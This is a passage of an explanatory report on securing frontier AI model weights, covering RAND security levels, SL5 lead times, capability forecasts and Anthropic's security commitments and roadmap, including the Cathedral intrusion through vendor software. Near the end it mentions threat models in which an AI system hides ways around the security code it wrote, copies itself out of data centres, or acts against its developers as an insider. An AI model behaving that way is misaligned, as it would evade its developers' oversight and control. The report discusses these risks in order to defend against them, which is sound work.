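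| Log every sensitive interaction | SL2 | Automatic alerts, insider investigations, finding tools that new rules would break |
| Make every device on the network visible and trackable | SL2 | Access rules based on the state of the device |
| Require physical security keys for sensitive access | SL2 | Reliable approval by two people |
| Review the security of vendors | SL2 | Strict limits on suppliers |
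| Keep an inventory of software | SL3 | Letting only approved programs run |

RAND calls centralising the weights a prerequisite for many other forms of security and control. Capping the data that can leave one building does not protect a forgotten copy of the weights in another. The experts RAND interviewed overwhelmingly agreed that modern, well-built security foundations are important, because a security team needs them to see and control what happens on its network.

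Some measures at the lower levels are slow. The table leaves out the narrow interfaces themselves, which need new software, and the full insider-threat programme, which needs staff and legal review. Even a simple measure can take a long time to reach every user and system, as Microsoft found with phishing-resistant sign-in. RAND's main concern at SL2 is such gaps in coverage. A developer can get most of the early benefit by starting with the people and machines that can reach the weights, then extending the measures to others.

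### The Cathedral intrusion

An intrusion at Anthropic in October 2026 tested several of these measures at once. On 26 October the *Washington Post* reported that a security start-up called Cathedral had used AI agents to get into the company's internal systems. Four former staff of the US Department of Government Efficiency had founded Cathedral months earlier, according to Chowdhary's *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (2026). Cathedral was working under Anthropic's programme for outside researchers who look for flaws and report them.

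Cathedral says the AI agents needed less than 12 hours to find a way into Anthropic through other companies' business software. They reached salary details, job offers, meeting transcripts and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models. Europa Press' *Agentes de IA de una 'startup' acceden a Anthropic aprovechando fallos* (2026) reported that Cathedral's draft report calls this a wake-up call for every American company.

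Anthropic confirmed the intrusion but described it as much less serious. It said Cathedral had spent days failing to break into Anthropic's own software before turning to the business tools, and had then reached only a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems. These held some business contacts and basic account records. The researchers did not reach source code, model weights or customers' conversations with Anthropic's models. An Anthropic spokesperson told the newspaper that "our monitoring flagged some of Cathedral's activity before they reported it" and that the company cut off access the same day (Tangermann, 2026, *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*).

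The two companies also disagree about Cathedral's conduct. Anthropic accuses it of exaggerating the implications for national security, breaking some of the programme's rules and not disclosing everything it did, according to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026). Cathedral replies that it followed good research practice and minimised its access to data. No independent party has settled the dispute, and each company has an interest in its own version, since Cathedral sells security tools and Anthropic sells access to its models.

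None of the controls involved needed a new building or chip. Outside researchers in Anthropic's programme found and reported the flaws, and the company's monitoring detected part of their activity. Its vendor management was weaker. Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI coding company Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's report for the *Washington Post* and thought that connecting outside applications to company systems was hard for everyone, but that Anthropic could have handled it better. 凤凰网 reports that an Anthropic employee who resigned publicly in September had already criticised the company for relying on ordinary commercial software.

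If Anthropic's account of the failed direct attempts is right, the intrusion also illustrates RAND's warning that extra investment against one kind of attack doesn't make up for gaps against another. Cathedral gave up on the well-defended route and took an easier one. A finished SL5 site would have made the weights even safer, but it would have protected the Slack messages only if researchers had moved those conversations onto the isolated network.

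The incident doesn't show whether the weights were safe from a hostile intruder. If Cathedral limited its access as it says it did, it may not have tried to get from the business systems to the machines that hold the weights. Anthropic's monitoring also flagged only "some" of the activity. A spy would have tried harder to avoid notice and would not have reported the rest.

### One level at a time, or several at once

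RAND generally recommends that a company put mature and effective versions of one level's controls in place before it invests in the next. Cost and effort rise steeply from level to level, and an expensive measure achieves little if an attacker can go around it. For example, a company would probably do better to fix careless password habits before it shields its server halls.

RAND makes an exception for a company that has to move up several security levels in a short time, such as a few years. That company may need to start the higher-level measures that take longest to put in place while still working on the lower levels.

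In the example, a developer that followed the general rule would spend the first 12 months centralising its weights and narrowing the interfaces before specifying its chips. It would finish in month 58 instead of month 46. Each further month spent perfecting the lower levels before ordering the chips would delay the finish by another month.

The exception seems to apply to leading developers. The 2026 reviews put OpenAI and Anthropic at or below SL3, and the SL5 Task Force wants SL5 to be possible by 2028 or 2029. A company that started the example plan in January 2027 would finish at the end of October 2030. With both the faster building and current chips, it would finish at the end of September 2029, but only if there were no delays.

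The best argument for RAND's general rule is that a security team can do only so much at once. Architects can draw up a site while software engineers track down copies of the weights, so those two projects hardly interfere. But the few people who understand state attackers may have to advise on every project. GAO therefore wants a schedule to show whether the people, equipment and money for each task will be available.

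Suppose the same small team has to locate the weights and specify the chips, and can do only one at a time. If the team starts with the chips, the project still finishes in month 46, but the company doesn't have its weights in one place until month 9. If the team starts with the weights, the company has them in one place by month 3, but the project finishes in month 49. The three-month delay seems worth accepting, because the company can't guard copies it doesn't know about. Hiring a few more specialists would be better than either option, if the company can find them.

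### What the SL5 Standard is for

The SL5 Standard applies RAND's exception to the highest level, since Thiergart and colleagues began with the slow measures and left most of the faster ones for later versions. The standard has 43 controls, or individual security requirements, in 10 families such as access control and personnel security. Like the overlay the Foundation for American Innovation proposed, it adds to NIST's SP 800-53.

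The standard is meant to protect against a state's top-priority operations, comparable to 1,000 people who work for years with up to $1 billion and know techniques well ahead of anything public. It is mainly for companies that automate their own AI research, and OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028, which helps explain the target of 2028 or 2029. The SL5 Task Force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* predicts that, on the default path, developers will probably automate AI research before they reach SL5.

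The Task Force, which began in March 2025, does not ask developers to operate at SL5 now. *About the SL5 Task Force and this standard* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) uses the six-month target for activation, but the Task Force's other web page gives a range of three to six months.

Activation time is the time between deciding to switch on a prepared security level and having it in force. A six-month target is demanding because it limits how much work a company can leave until after the decision. In the example, installing the chips takes four months, so the company could keep them in secure storage until it decides that SL5 is necessary. Vetting the staff takes twelve months and has to happen beforehand. Moving research onto the isolated network takes nine months, so at least three months of that work also has to happen before the decision.

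A developer could therefore have a finished building, the right chips and a list of vetted staff, and still miss the target because its researchers had never worked on the isolated network. To prevent this, some of them would have to start working under SL5, despite the inconvenience, before the company was required to adopt it.

### The case for optionality

The Institute for Progress argues for this kind of early preparation at the national level too. It wants the US government to develop the tools for SL5 within two or three years, without necessarily deploying all of them, and argues that having the option does not in itself slow AI progress.

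A rough calculation shows when preparation is worthwhile. Suppose a company decides that it needs SL5 on the day its model crosses a capability threshold. If it has prepared, the protection gap is 6 months. If it starts the example plan that day, the gap is 46 months. Let *p* be the chance that it will ever need SL5, *D* the expected harm from each month of the gap, and *C* the cost of preparing early. Preparation is worthwhile if

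*p* × 40 × *D* > *C*

With *p* at one in four, the company should prepare if ten months without protection would do more harm than the preparation costs. *D* is very hard to estimate, and much of the harm would fall on people outside the company. The Institute for Progress gives the example of a foreign state planting backdoors in AI systems for use in wartime, which would not affect the company's profits in peacetime. If the company bore only a tenth of the harm and considered only its own losses, it would prepare only if one month's total harm exceeded the cost of preparation. Competition further discourages preparation, because a company that spends heavily on security may fall behind rivals that don't. Both points support some public funding or a requirement that applies to all companies.

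#### Wasted spending

The most obvious objection is that the company may never need SL5, or may fail before needing it, and would then lose most of what it had spent.

But a company doesn't have to commit all the money at the start. In the example, it spends the first six months locating copies of its weights, designing a site, specifying chips and writing vetting rules, which takes skilled people but little capital. Construction begins in month 9, and the company can reconsider then, with a finished design and a better idea of what its models can do. If it cancels, it keeps the centralised weights and the vetting programme, which are useful at lower security levels too. The chips are on the critical path, and influencing them costs least at the very beginning.

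The objection is much stronger once construction begins. Adding features with long lead times to ordinary data centres limits the loss, but a developer that would have to build a separate SL5 site from scratch has a harder decision and will probably want a government to share the cost.

#### Designs that go stale

A company that prepares early also has to build to requirements that may change. Thiergart and colleagues expect significant refinement of their draft and say new evidence may change its requirements. They published it in March 2026 and had updated it by June. Besides the open questions about long-distance links and private vetting, they don't know whether anyone can reliably detect data designed to corrupt a model.

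A wrong guess can do more harm in one direction than in the other. Suppose a company builds one large site because it expects links between distant sites to be unsafe, and researchers later show that the links can be made safe. The company has paid for a larger site than it needed, but the site still works. If it instead builds several small sites and the links turn out to be unsafe, it may be unable to train its largest models securely. While such a question is open, the safer choice is usually the design that works under either answer, even if it costs more.

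An accurate inventory of weights, a vetted workforce and a continuous building shell should remain useful under most versions of the standard. Chips become outdated faster than any other preparation, and a stock bought in 2027 for use in 2030 would be badly out of date. A developer would do better to buy whatever chips are current when it needs them. It still urgently needs to specify the security features, so that it can persuade its supplier to include them in every generation.

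#### Readiness that nobody has exercised

A company could also prepare well on paper and discover during activation that the plan doesn't work. The break-in at Y-12 exposed weaknesses of this kind. If an SL5 site stood idle for two years, vetted staff would leave, its software would fall behind the version researchers use, and people would forget why a particular door had to stay shut.

The Institute for Progress proposes pilot sites that would run sensitive work for government clients from the beginning, so their staff would practise the security procedures every day. It also wants the government to attack strategically important AI systems in quarterly exercises. The National Security Agency, US Cyber Command and the CIA would use previously unknown software flaws, physical break-ins, deception and insiders' credentials, and the operators would have to fix critical problems quickly. Commercial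 testers cannot imitate a state this well. But the agencies would need legal authority and many scarce specialists, so a developer shouldn't wait for these exercises before starting its own.

The simplest exercise would be to move one research team onto the isolated network for a month and record how long the move takes, which tools fail and how much slower the work becomes. If moving 50 people takes three months, the company has good reason to doubt that it can move 1,000 in six. Repeating the exercise each year with a different team would also increase the number of researchers who know how to work on the network.

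Exercises can't remove the commercial cost of activation, so executives would have strong reasons to put off the decision even if everything else were ready. Being able to activate within six months could make this worse, because they could argue each month that they still have time. A company can reduce the temptation by writing down in advance what would trigger activation and giving someone other than the head of research the authority to order it.

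## Setting start dates when capability forecasts are uncertain

A developer has to begin the slow preparation for SL5 on the strength of a forecast. The length of the protection gap is

max(0, *s* + *L* − *t*)

The developer chooses the start date *s* but has to guess both the lead time *L* and the threshold date *t*. Finishing before *t* leaves a gap of zero, not a negative one, so finishing a year early in one possible future doesn't offset finishing a year late in another. A plan that is on time on average can therefore still leave a long expected gap.

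### What a year's delay costs

Suppose a security programme takes 30 months and the threshold could fall on any of four dates. The probabilities are invented for illustration.

| Threshold | Probability | Gap if the developer starts now | Gap if it waits a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 12 | 0.2 | 18 months | 30 months |
| Month 24 | 0.3 | 6 months | 18 months |
| Month 36 | 0.3 | None | 6 months |
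| Month 60 | 0.2 | None | None |
| Expected gap | | 5.4 months | 13.2 months |

A developer that starts now is late with probability 0.5, and one that waits a year is late with probability 0.8. The average threshold date is month 32.4, so a planner who used only the average would think that starting now left more than two months to spare. To reduce the chance of being late to 0.2, the developer would have to finish by month 24, which would have required starting six months ago.

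Each month of delay lengthens the expected gap by a fraction of a month equal to the probability that the programme will be late. In the example, each of the first six months of delay adds 0.5 months, and each of the next six adds 0.8 months.

Waiting saves money for a while, possibly a lot. In the 2024 talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, the head of Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies AI misuse, guessed that SL5 would take about a third of an AI company's budget. The developer would also know more after waiting a year, but it can learn the same things during the design stage, which is cheap.

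The lead time is also uncertain, which lengthens the expected gap. If the programme is equally likely to take 18 or 42 months, its average length is still 30 months, but the expected gap for a developer that starts now rises from 5.4 to 7.2 months. Real estimates vary more widely. The Palisade speaker relayed RAND's suggestion that some of the research and development for SL5 might take as long as five years, while the Institute for Progress estimated two or three. A forecast published alongside the *AI 2027* scenario put the time needed to get from SL3 to SL5 at only 12 months.

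### Starting on a date or on a warning sign

A developer can start upgrades on a fixed date or wait for a warning sign, such as a model completing research tasks of a certain length without help. Suppose the sign appears six months before the capability threshold. A developer that only then starts a 30-month programme will finish 24 months after the threshold, whenever the threshold falls. A developer that has already done the slow work and needs only six months to activate the upgrades will finish in time.

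The last two rows of the next table split the 30 months into 24 of preparation and 6 of activation. The columns give the gap in months for each threshold date.

| Plan | Month 12 | Month 24 | Month 36 | Month 60 | Expected gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start everything now | 18 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 5.4 |
| Start everything when the warning comes | 24 | 24 | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Prepare now, activate when the warning comes | 18 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 5.4 |
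| Prepare now, but the warning never comes | 18 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 8.4 |

If the threshold falls at month 12, the warning comes at month 6, when the developer is a quarter of the way through its preparation. It still can't activate SL5 until month 24, so the gap is 18 months, the same as with no warning. A warning sign is useful only if preparation is nearly finished when it appears.

Preparing now and activating on a warning sign gives the same expected gap as doing everything at once, but is much easier on researchers. If the threshold falls at month 60, they spend 30 fewer months working under SL5. A warning sign therefore seems right for activation, and a calendar date for the slow preparation, since builders and chip suppliers also need dates in their contracts.

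The plan relies on noticing the sign in time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. Their organisation, METR, evaluates AI models and had unusually good access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but much of the evidence still had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic then redacted most of what METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. A government or supplier that waits for public warning signs will therefore see less than the developer does.

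Developers may also get less warning than they planned for. AP (2026) reported, citing METR's assessment, that Anthropic is developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. If progress doubled in speed, a sign that used to appear six months before a threshold would give only three months' notice. If the upgrade needed the full six months, even a fully prepared developer would finish it three months after the threshold.

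### How good the forecasts have been

Most recent forecasts underestimated AI progress. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and only company leaders mostly overestimated it.

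| Forecast | Predicted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems (Todd) | 32 percent by the end of 2026, 97 percent in 2030 | 40 percent by the end of 2025, 94 percent by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test (Todd) | 23 percent by the end of 2026 | 53 percent by the end of 2025 |
| Models complete three-hour tasks 80 percent of the time (most forecasters) | End of 2026 | April 2026 |
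| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic (superforecasters) | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a mathematics problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | About 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd chose which forecasts to review, and several are his own. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or GDP by now. But a capability threshold is more like a test score than like GDP, so the errors in the table are the relevant ones for security planning.

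Forecasts for a single year were better. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40 percent, and the result was 40.7 percent. The one clear miss was Cybench, a set of 40 problems from professional hacking competitions, where forecasters were 20 percentage points too low. Security planners still have a problem, because their projects take longer than a year and so depend on longer-range forecasts, which have been wrong most often. The worst one-year error was also in hacking, the skill that attackers want.

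A forecaster's estimates can also change faster than a building project can. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, regularly updates its forecasts. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had hardly changed.

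METR's assessment then implied that AI was making Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. In August, even the group's most aggressive model had given less than a 4 percent chance of such a large speed-up by November. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They define this as AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Three months earlier, the most bullish of them had given it a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029.

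The new forecast could be wrong as well. METR would not have been surprised by a true overall speed-up of 1.3 to 3 times, and Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warned of possible errors. A developer that moved its start date after each of these updates would have brought it forward by over a year in April, left it alone in August, and discovered in November that the right date had passed. It would do better to commit to the cheap early work whatever the forecasts, and use new forecasts to decide how fast to build.

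### March 2028 against the SL5 date

In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI set March 2028 as its target for an automated AI researcher that works under human supervision, which is close to the threshold that SL5 is meant for. By its own measurements, the company had already met its earlier goal of building an automated "research intern" by September 2026. The intern can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

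If OpenAI meets its March 2028 target, developers will have SL5 in time only by reaching it in the first three months of the SL5 Task Force's 2028–2029 range. A 30-month programme that began in January 2027 would finish at the end of June 2029, about 15 months after the target date. A programme of that length would have had to start around September 2025 to finish by March 2028.

Todd's rule of thumb for company leaders' predictions suggests OpenAI could take longer. He found that what leaders predicted for the next six months tended to happen in six to 18. At the same ratio, the 15 months from December 2026 to March 2028 would become 15 to 45, and the automated researcher would arrive between March 2028 and September 2030. The June 2029 finish falls near the middle of that range, so a developer that started now would have roughly an even chance of being ready. But the rule is based on much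 shorter predictions, and OpenAI's record on its intern goal is a reason not to move the date back very far.

In May 2025, Thiergart thought the work on SL5 needed to happen within one to two years and was already about three years late. At the time, her Task Force aimed to make SL5 possible within three years, ideally sooner. Its current range runs to the end of 2029, up to a year and a half later than that goal. Meanwhile, the *AI 2027* team has brought its forecasts forward.

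### The *AI 2027* security forecast

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail how AI might develop through 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues considered 2027 the single most likely year for human-level AI, though their median was later. Their forecast is one of the few public ones that give dates for both capability and security. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025) explains the security side. It calls the leading American company OpenBrain and splits RAND's scale in two, one for model weights and one for research secrets.

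| OpenBrain | December 2024 | December 2025 | December 2026 | April 2027 | August 2027 | December 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security level for weights | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Security level for secrets | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Staff with access to the main secrets | 1,000 | 1,500 | 2,000 | 300 | 200 | 100 |
| Spies or coerced staff among them | 5 | 10 | 20 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

(Dean's written explanation puts level 5 for secrets in 2028, a little later than his table.)

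To reach a given level for weights, a company must have a 95 percent chance of stopping the matching class of attacker from stealing them within two months. For secrets, the company must keep the attacker from getting more than one kilobyte of the ten most valuable kilobytes from the past month.

The two-month limit makes level 5 easier to reach than RAND's SL5, whose attackers can work for years. OpenBrain's largest model takes up 10 terabytes, so copying it would take two months if outgoing data were capped at about 15 megabits per second. The two-month limit suits a race in which a model is out of date within months, but is much less suitable for a model that could help someone build a weapon, because that model would be just as dangerous in the third month.

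#### Where the twelve months came from

In Dean's forecast, China steals OpenBrain's weights in early 2027. The US government finds out within a month and steps in. With the government's top-priority help and increasingly capable AI, the company goes from security level 3 to level 5 in about 12 months. By the end of that year, its best model makes AI research 1,000 times faster.

Dean based the 12 months on a January 2025 poll of about ten security professionals, rather than adding up the durations of construction, chip design and vetting. They gave a 33 percent chance that the government would urgently raise security to SL5 within six months of learning of such a theft. Since they thought six months unlikely, he chose twelve. They also gave a 42 percent chance that Stargate, OpenAI's giant computing project, or a cluster of similar size would meet SL5 before 2028. Dean raised this figure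 because his scenario has faster AI progress and more government involvement.

An earlier poll, at a workshop in Berkeley in November 2024, had 27 respondents:

- 78 percent agreed that a state would most likely steal leading model weights from a US company before 2030.
- 63 percent agreed that no company would achieve SL5 for its weights without government help and either a legal requirement or strong legal incentives.
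- 56 percent disagreed that a government which made AI security its top defence priority, with over $100 billion, could bring a whole leading AI effort to SL5 in under six months, and 22 percent agreed.

People who attend such workshops probably worry about theft more than most. Even taken at face value, the last answer gives only a lower limit for the lead time, because someone who expected SL5 to take five years would have answered the same way as someone who expected it to take eight months.

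It is also doubtful that OpenBrain's last spy would lose access when the company cuts the group from 200 to 100, as Dean assumes. The January group estimated a 51 percent chance that 200 top researchers in a US government project would include at least one foreign spy or coerced person, even if they were selected to avoid this. If each person carries the same independent risk, a group of 100 would still have about a 30 percent chance of including one.

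Critics of the scenario have focused on its caps on outgoing data. If a cap means that stealing a 10-terabyte model takes two months, stealing a one-terabyte model takes only six days, and developers may start to prefer smaller models with more reinforcement learning. A rival can also train its own model on a better model's outputs, without stealing the weights. Both objections seem sound, though a developer can address the first by lowering the cap as its models shrink.

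The forecast is also a poor plan, because the government's effort starts only in response to a theft. By then the attacker has the weights, so the new security protects only later models.

#### How 2026 turned out

Dean put OpenBrain's security for weights at level 3 for December 2026. That was close, as the reviews reported that month put OpenAI and Anthropic at or below SL3. His level 2 for secrets may have been too high. Hacktron's researchers took control of two employee accounts when they broke into OpenAI, and *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China* (Harjas, 2026) dates that intrusion to July. Cathedral reached Anthropic's internal messages within hours.

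His hacking forecast was close. He expected the best AI to score 80 percent on Cybench by December 2025, and the actual score was 82 percent, although his forecast was for the best unreleased model under slightly different rules.

Estimates of general AI progress relative to the AI 2027 scenario rose during 2026. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found in February that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo raised the estimate to about 75 percent in July. Revenue was well ahead of the scenario, which had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026. Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year at that time, according to Todd. By November, Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI's speed-up of research was five months ahead of the scenario.

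The events of 2026 can't test the 12-month estimate, because the effort it describes begins in 2027. But a real company would now have to rise two security levels in a year, after OpenAI and Anthropic apparently rose less than one in the previous eighteen months. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* outlines a national effort of the kind Dean imagined, and the 12 months would start only when a government adopted it.

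According to the November update, which Dean helped write, China will probably be able to steal the recipe and maybe the weights if a company trains a superhuman AI researcher in the near future. The scenario team now thinks the scenario's capability dates are roughly right and that security is unlikely to be ready in time.

### Whether AI can shorten the lead times

Dean's 12 months would be more plausible if AI could do much of the work. Public measurements of how much time AI saves on large security projects are hard to find, so estimates have to be based on the kinds of work involved.

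| Work | What AI can probably speed up | What it can't speed up much |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Reviewing code, finding and fixing flaws, listing the programs that read the weights | Getting hundreds of teams to change how they work |
| Buildings | Drawings, checklists, construction records | Permits, deliveries, pouring concrete, inspections |
| Chips | Designing and checking circuits, writing firmware | Manufacturing, and the supplier's own schedule |
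| Vetting | Searching records, following up alerts | Interviews, legal limits, decisions about a person's loyalty |

OpenAI's experience suggests caution even about software. AI agents help its researchers write code faster and run more experiments, but OpenAI expects overall progress to increase less than coding speed or the number of experiments, because research has many other bottlenecks. Security projects have more bottlenecks than research does.

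The length of the 46-month plan in the previous section depends largely on the slow items. Even if AI instantly did all the design, specification and rule-writing for the site, the chips and the vetting, along with the software work on the weights, the project would still take 40 months, because the chips take 36 months to design and supply and four to install. If AI also halved the 36 months, the project would take 33 months, and the building work and the researchers' move to the new network would determine the finish date.

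AI could help more by reducing the number of people who need access. A company that automates most of its research might have only 100 people to vet to the highest standard, as in Dean's forecast, instead of 2,000. That would shorten the interview queue and make the secure offices smaller. But the AI systems that replace those people become insiders too, and the current draft by Thiergart and colleagues has no measures specific to AI models that act against their developers.

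AI help with security work also tends to arrive late, since a model that can do much of the work is probably near the threshold itself. In the 30-month example, suppose a third of the programme is software and design work that can't overlap with the rest, and AI makes it ten times faster. The programme then takes 21 months, and the expected gap for a developer that starts now falls from 5.4 months to 1.8. But if the same AI also doubles the pace of progress, the four threshold dates move to months 6, 12, 18 and 30, and the expected gap rises to 6.6 months. That is longer than the 5.4 months without AI, though much shorter than the 13.8 months expected if progress doubled and the programme still took 30 months.

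AI also helps attackers. The Palisade speaker pointed out in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* that ordinary computers have become much harder to break into since 2000, but state hackers have kept up by spending heavily on new flaws. AI makes those flaws cheaper to find. Dean tentatively expects defenders to have the advantage from around 2028. Until then, developers have to rely on systems that people wrote and nobody has fully checked.

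Using AI to write the defences adds a risk. Dean thinks that by late 2027 AI may have written most of the security code in use, and that a model with its own aims could have hidden ways around it. He gives OpenBrain's best model a 30 percent chance of being able to copy itself out of the company's data centres in December 2027, the same month the weights reach level 5. People, or separate tools that the model cannot influence, would have to check the most important code, which would use up some of the time saved by using AI.

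A developer has an advantage over most attackers because it can use its strongest models before anyone outside has them. If it holds back each new model for a few weeks and uses it to look for flaws in the systems that guard the weights, it can fix some of those flaws before attackers get a similar tool. It loses this advantage if someone steals the unreleased model.

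## What AI developers have promised to have in place at each capability threshold

Leading AI developers have mostly tied their security upgrades to their models' capabilities rather than to dates. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, lists Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta and xAI among them. The policies began as voluntary promises, but lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union later built on them.

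These policies have an if-then design. If a model passes a capability threshold, the developer must have certain safeguards in place, often including a stated level of security for the model's weights. This design is appealing because a developer doesn't have to guess when its models will become dangerous or pay for strong protection before they do.

### Why the work has to start before the threshold

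An if-then commitment sets when a protection must be working but not when work on it must begin. If the developer starts only when its model crosses the threshold, the protection gap lasts for the whole lead time, which is nearly four years in the 46-month plan. The developer can then avoid the gap only by not training or using the model until the protection is working.

A developer that has promised to stop until its security is ready loses months of progress and revenue if it is late, so it has a strong reason to start the security work early. Without the promise, a late developer exposes everyone to the theft of a dangerous model. But outsiders will believe the promise only if the stop would be fairly short. A company that had prepared SL5 and needed six months to activate it might conceivably wait that long, but it is hard to imagine one waiting 46 months while its competitors carried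 on.

Developers can also build in a warning margin. Under its first policy, Anthropic was supposed to test whether a model was at least a factor of six in effective compute away from a threshold. Effective compute combines computing power with improvements in algorithms. Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses ninefold growth a year as an example of normal progress. At that rate, a sixfold margin lasts about ten months, and if progress is twice as fast, it lasts about five. Ten months is enough time to introduce new access rules but far too little to construct a building or develop a chip. Anthropic replaced the fixed margin with informal estimates in October 2024 because nobody could reliably predict how much a model would improve with more compute.

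### Anthropic's promises from 2023 to 2025

In its first policy, Anthropic promised to pause development and release if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. The only exception was for an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rival about to cause a catastrophe. In October 2024 Anthropic widened the exception to cover any other developer about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund point out that all the commitments were therefore conditional in principle. Many readers still thought the pause was binding, and Anthropic did not correct them.

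Anthropic published its plan for the first big upgrade, ASL-3, in October 2024, when many of the measures in it were already in place (Anthropic, 2026). They included several internal clearance levels, tools that let researchers work without direct access to the weights, sweeps for listening devices, and decoy files that look like model weights and raise an alarm when an intruder opens them. When Anthropic activated ASL-3 in May 2025, the protections also included limits on outbound bandwidth, which the plan had not mentioned. The upgrade came 20 months after Anthropic's first policy and consisted largely of software and access rules. Google and Microsoft needed about as long for similar work.

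On 14 May 2025, days before switching to ASL-3, Anthropic narrowed the range of attackers the standard had to protect against. The standard had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and any insider working for a state.

Anthropic's first reason was that the weapons risk behind ASL-3 comes from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, and that they are more likely to get around the safeguards by tricking a public model into answering than by stealing the weights. Its second was that so few employees could steal the weights that they hardly affected the risk.

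The first reason is plausible if an employee sells a copy to one buyer, but much weaker if an employee posts the weights online, because everyone would then have the unguarded model permanently. The second reason depends on how carefully the company has vetted those few employees, and vetting is one of the slowest protections to build.

### The split of February 2026

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic has revised the policy four times since, most recently on 8 July, and has kept this division.

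| What the model can do | Security that Anthropic promises on its own | Security that Anthropic recommends to the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons | ASL-3 or better | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
| Replace the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | ASL-3 or better | Roughly SL4 |
| Replace Anthropic's researchers, or double the pace of AI progress | Research projects on extreme security, and monitoring of all critical development work | Roughly SL4, and controls on insiders up to and including the chief executive |

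At the highest threshold, Anthropic has promised to complete projects but not to reach a particular level of security. It recommends that even malicious staff with the most access be unable to do much harm, but its own plan for that stage relies on monitoring to detect them.

Anthropic will go further in three situations. If it is clearly ahead of every competitor in automating AI research, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its competitors at that level can make such an argument, it will match or exceed their safeguards, delaying development if necessary. If one competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will try to match it, but won't necessarily delay development to do so.

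In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi points out that this list omits the most likely case, a close race against a competitor with worse safeguards. He presumes Anthropic would then carry on.

It may also be hard to tell when Anthropic has reached the top threshold. Under the July wording, AI progress must be at least twice as fast as the company would expect without much help from AI, and twice as fast as its best earlier run over at least three generations of models. If AI made research far more productive but something else slowed down and kept overall progress level, the threshold would not count as crossed. A twofold speed-up also lies well inside the range that METR thought possible for Anthropic in October 2026.

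### The dates on Anthropic's roadmap

Anthropic publishes its goals with target dates separately, in a Frontier Safety Roadmap that it can change at any time. It describes them as public goals rather than hard commitments. In the 19 October edition, Anthropic (2026) gave the following position on security.

| Goal | Target date | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Choose and start two "moonshot" projects on extreme security | – | Completed by 2 April 2026 |
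| Moonshot: try out AI research under extreme security | 15 May 2026, later 30 September | "Broadly achieved" |
| Moonshot: check that a model's output comes from the right weights | 15 May 2026, later 30 September | Achieved with a prototype on live systems |
| Keep central records of all critical AI development and have AI search them for threats ("eyes on everything") | 1 January 2027 | In progress |
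| Complete a strong majority of a list of security improvements ("leveling up") | 1 July 2027 | In progress, with goals added for data centres and computing platforms |

The first moonshot is the most relevant to SL5. Anthropic built a prototype of its main workflows for an air-gapped network and ran real work in it to find out how much productivity it would lose. It also listed the controls it would need and began introducing them. But it gave little attention to the physical security to match, preferring to spend the effort elsewhere, so it has made less progress on the walls, guards and shielding, which take longest.

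Anthropic's view of isolation has also shifted. In its roadmap of 5 May, Anthropic (2026) doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, which is when it thought powerful AI might arrive. By October it planned to run some models in isolated environments in the near future. The two statements are compatible, because running a finished model in isolation is much easier than moving research into an isolated network, but the October plan is still an advance.

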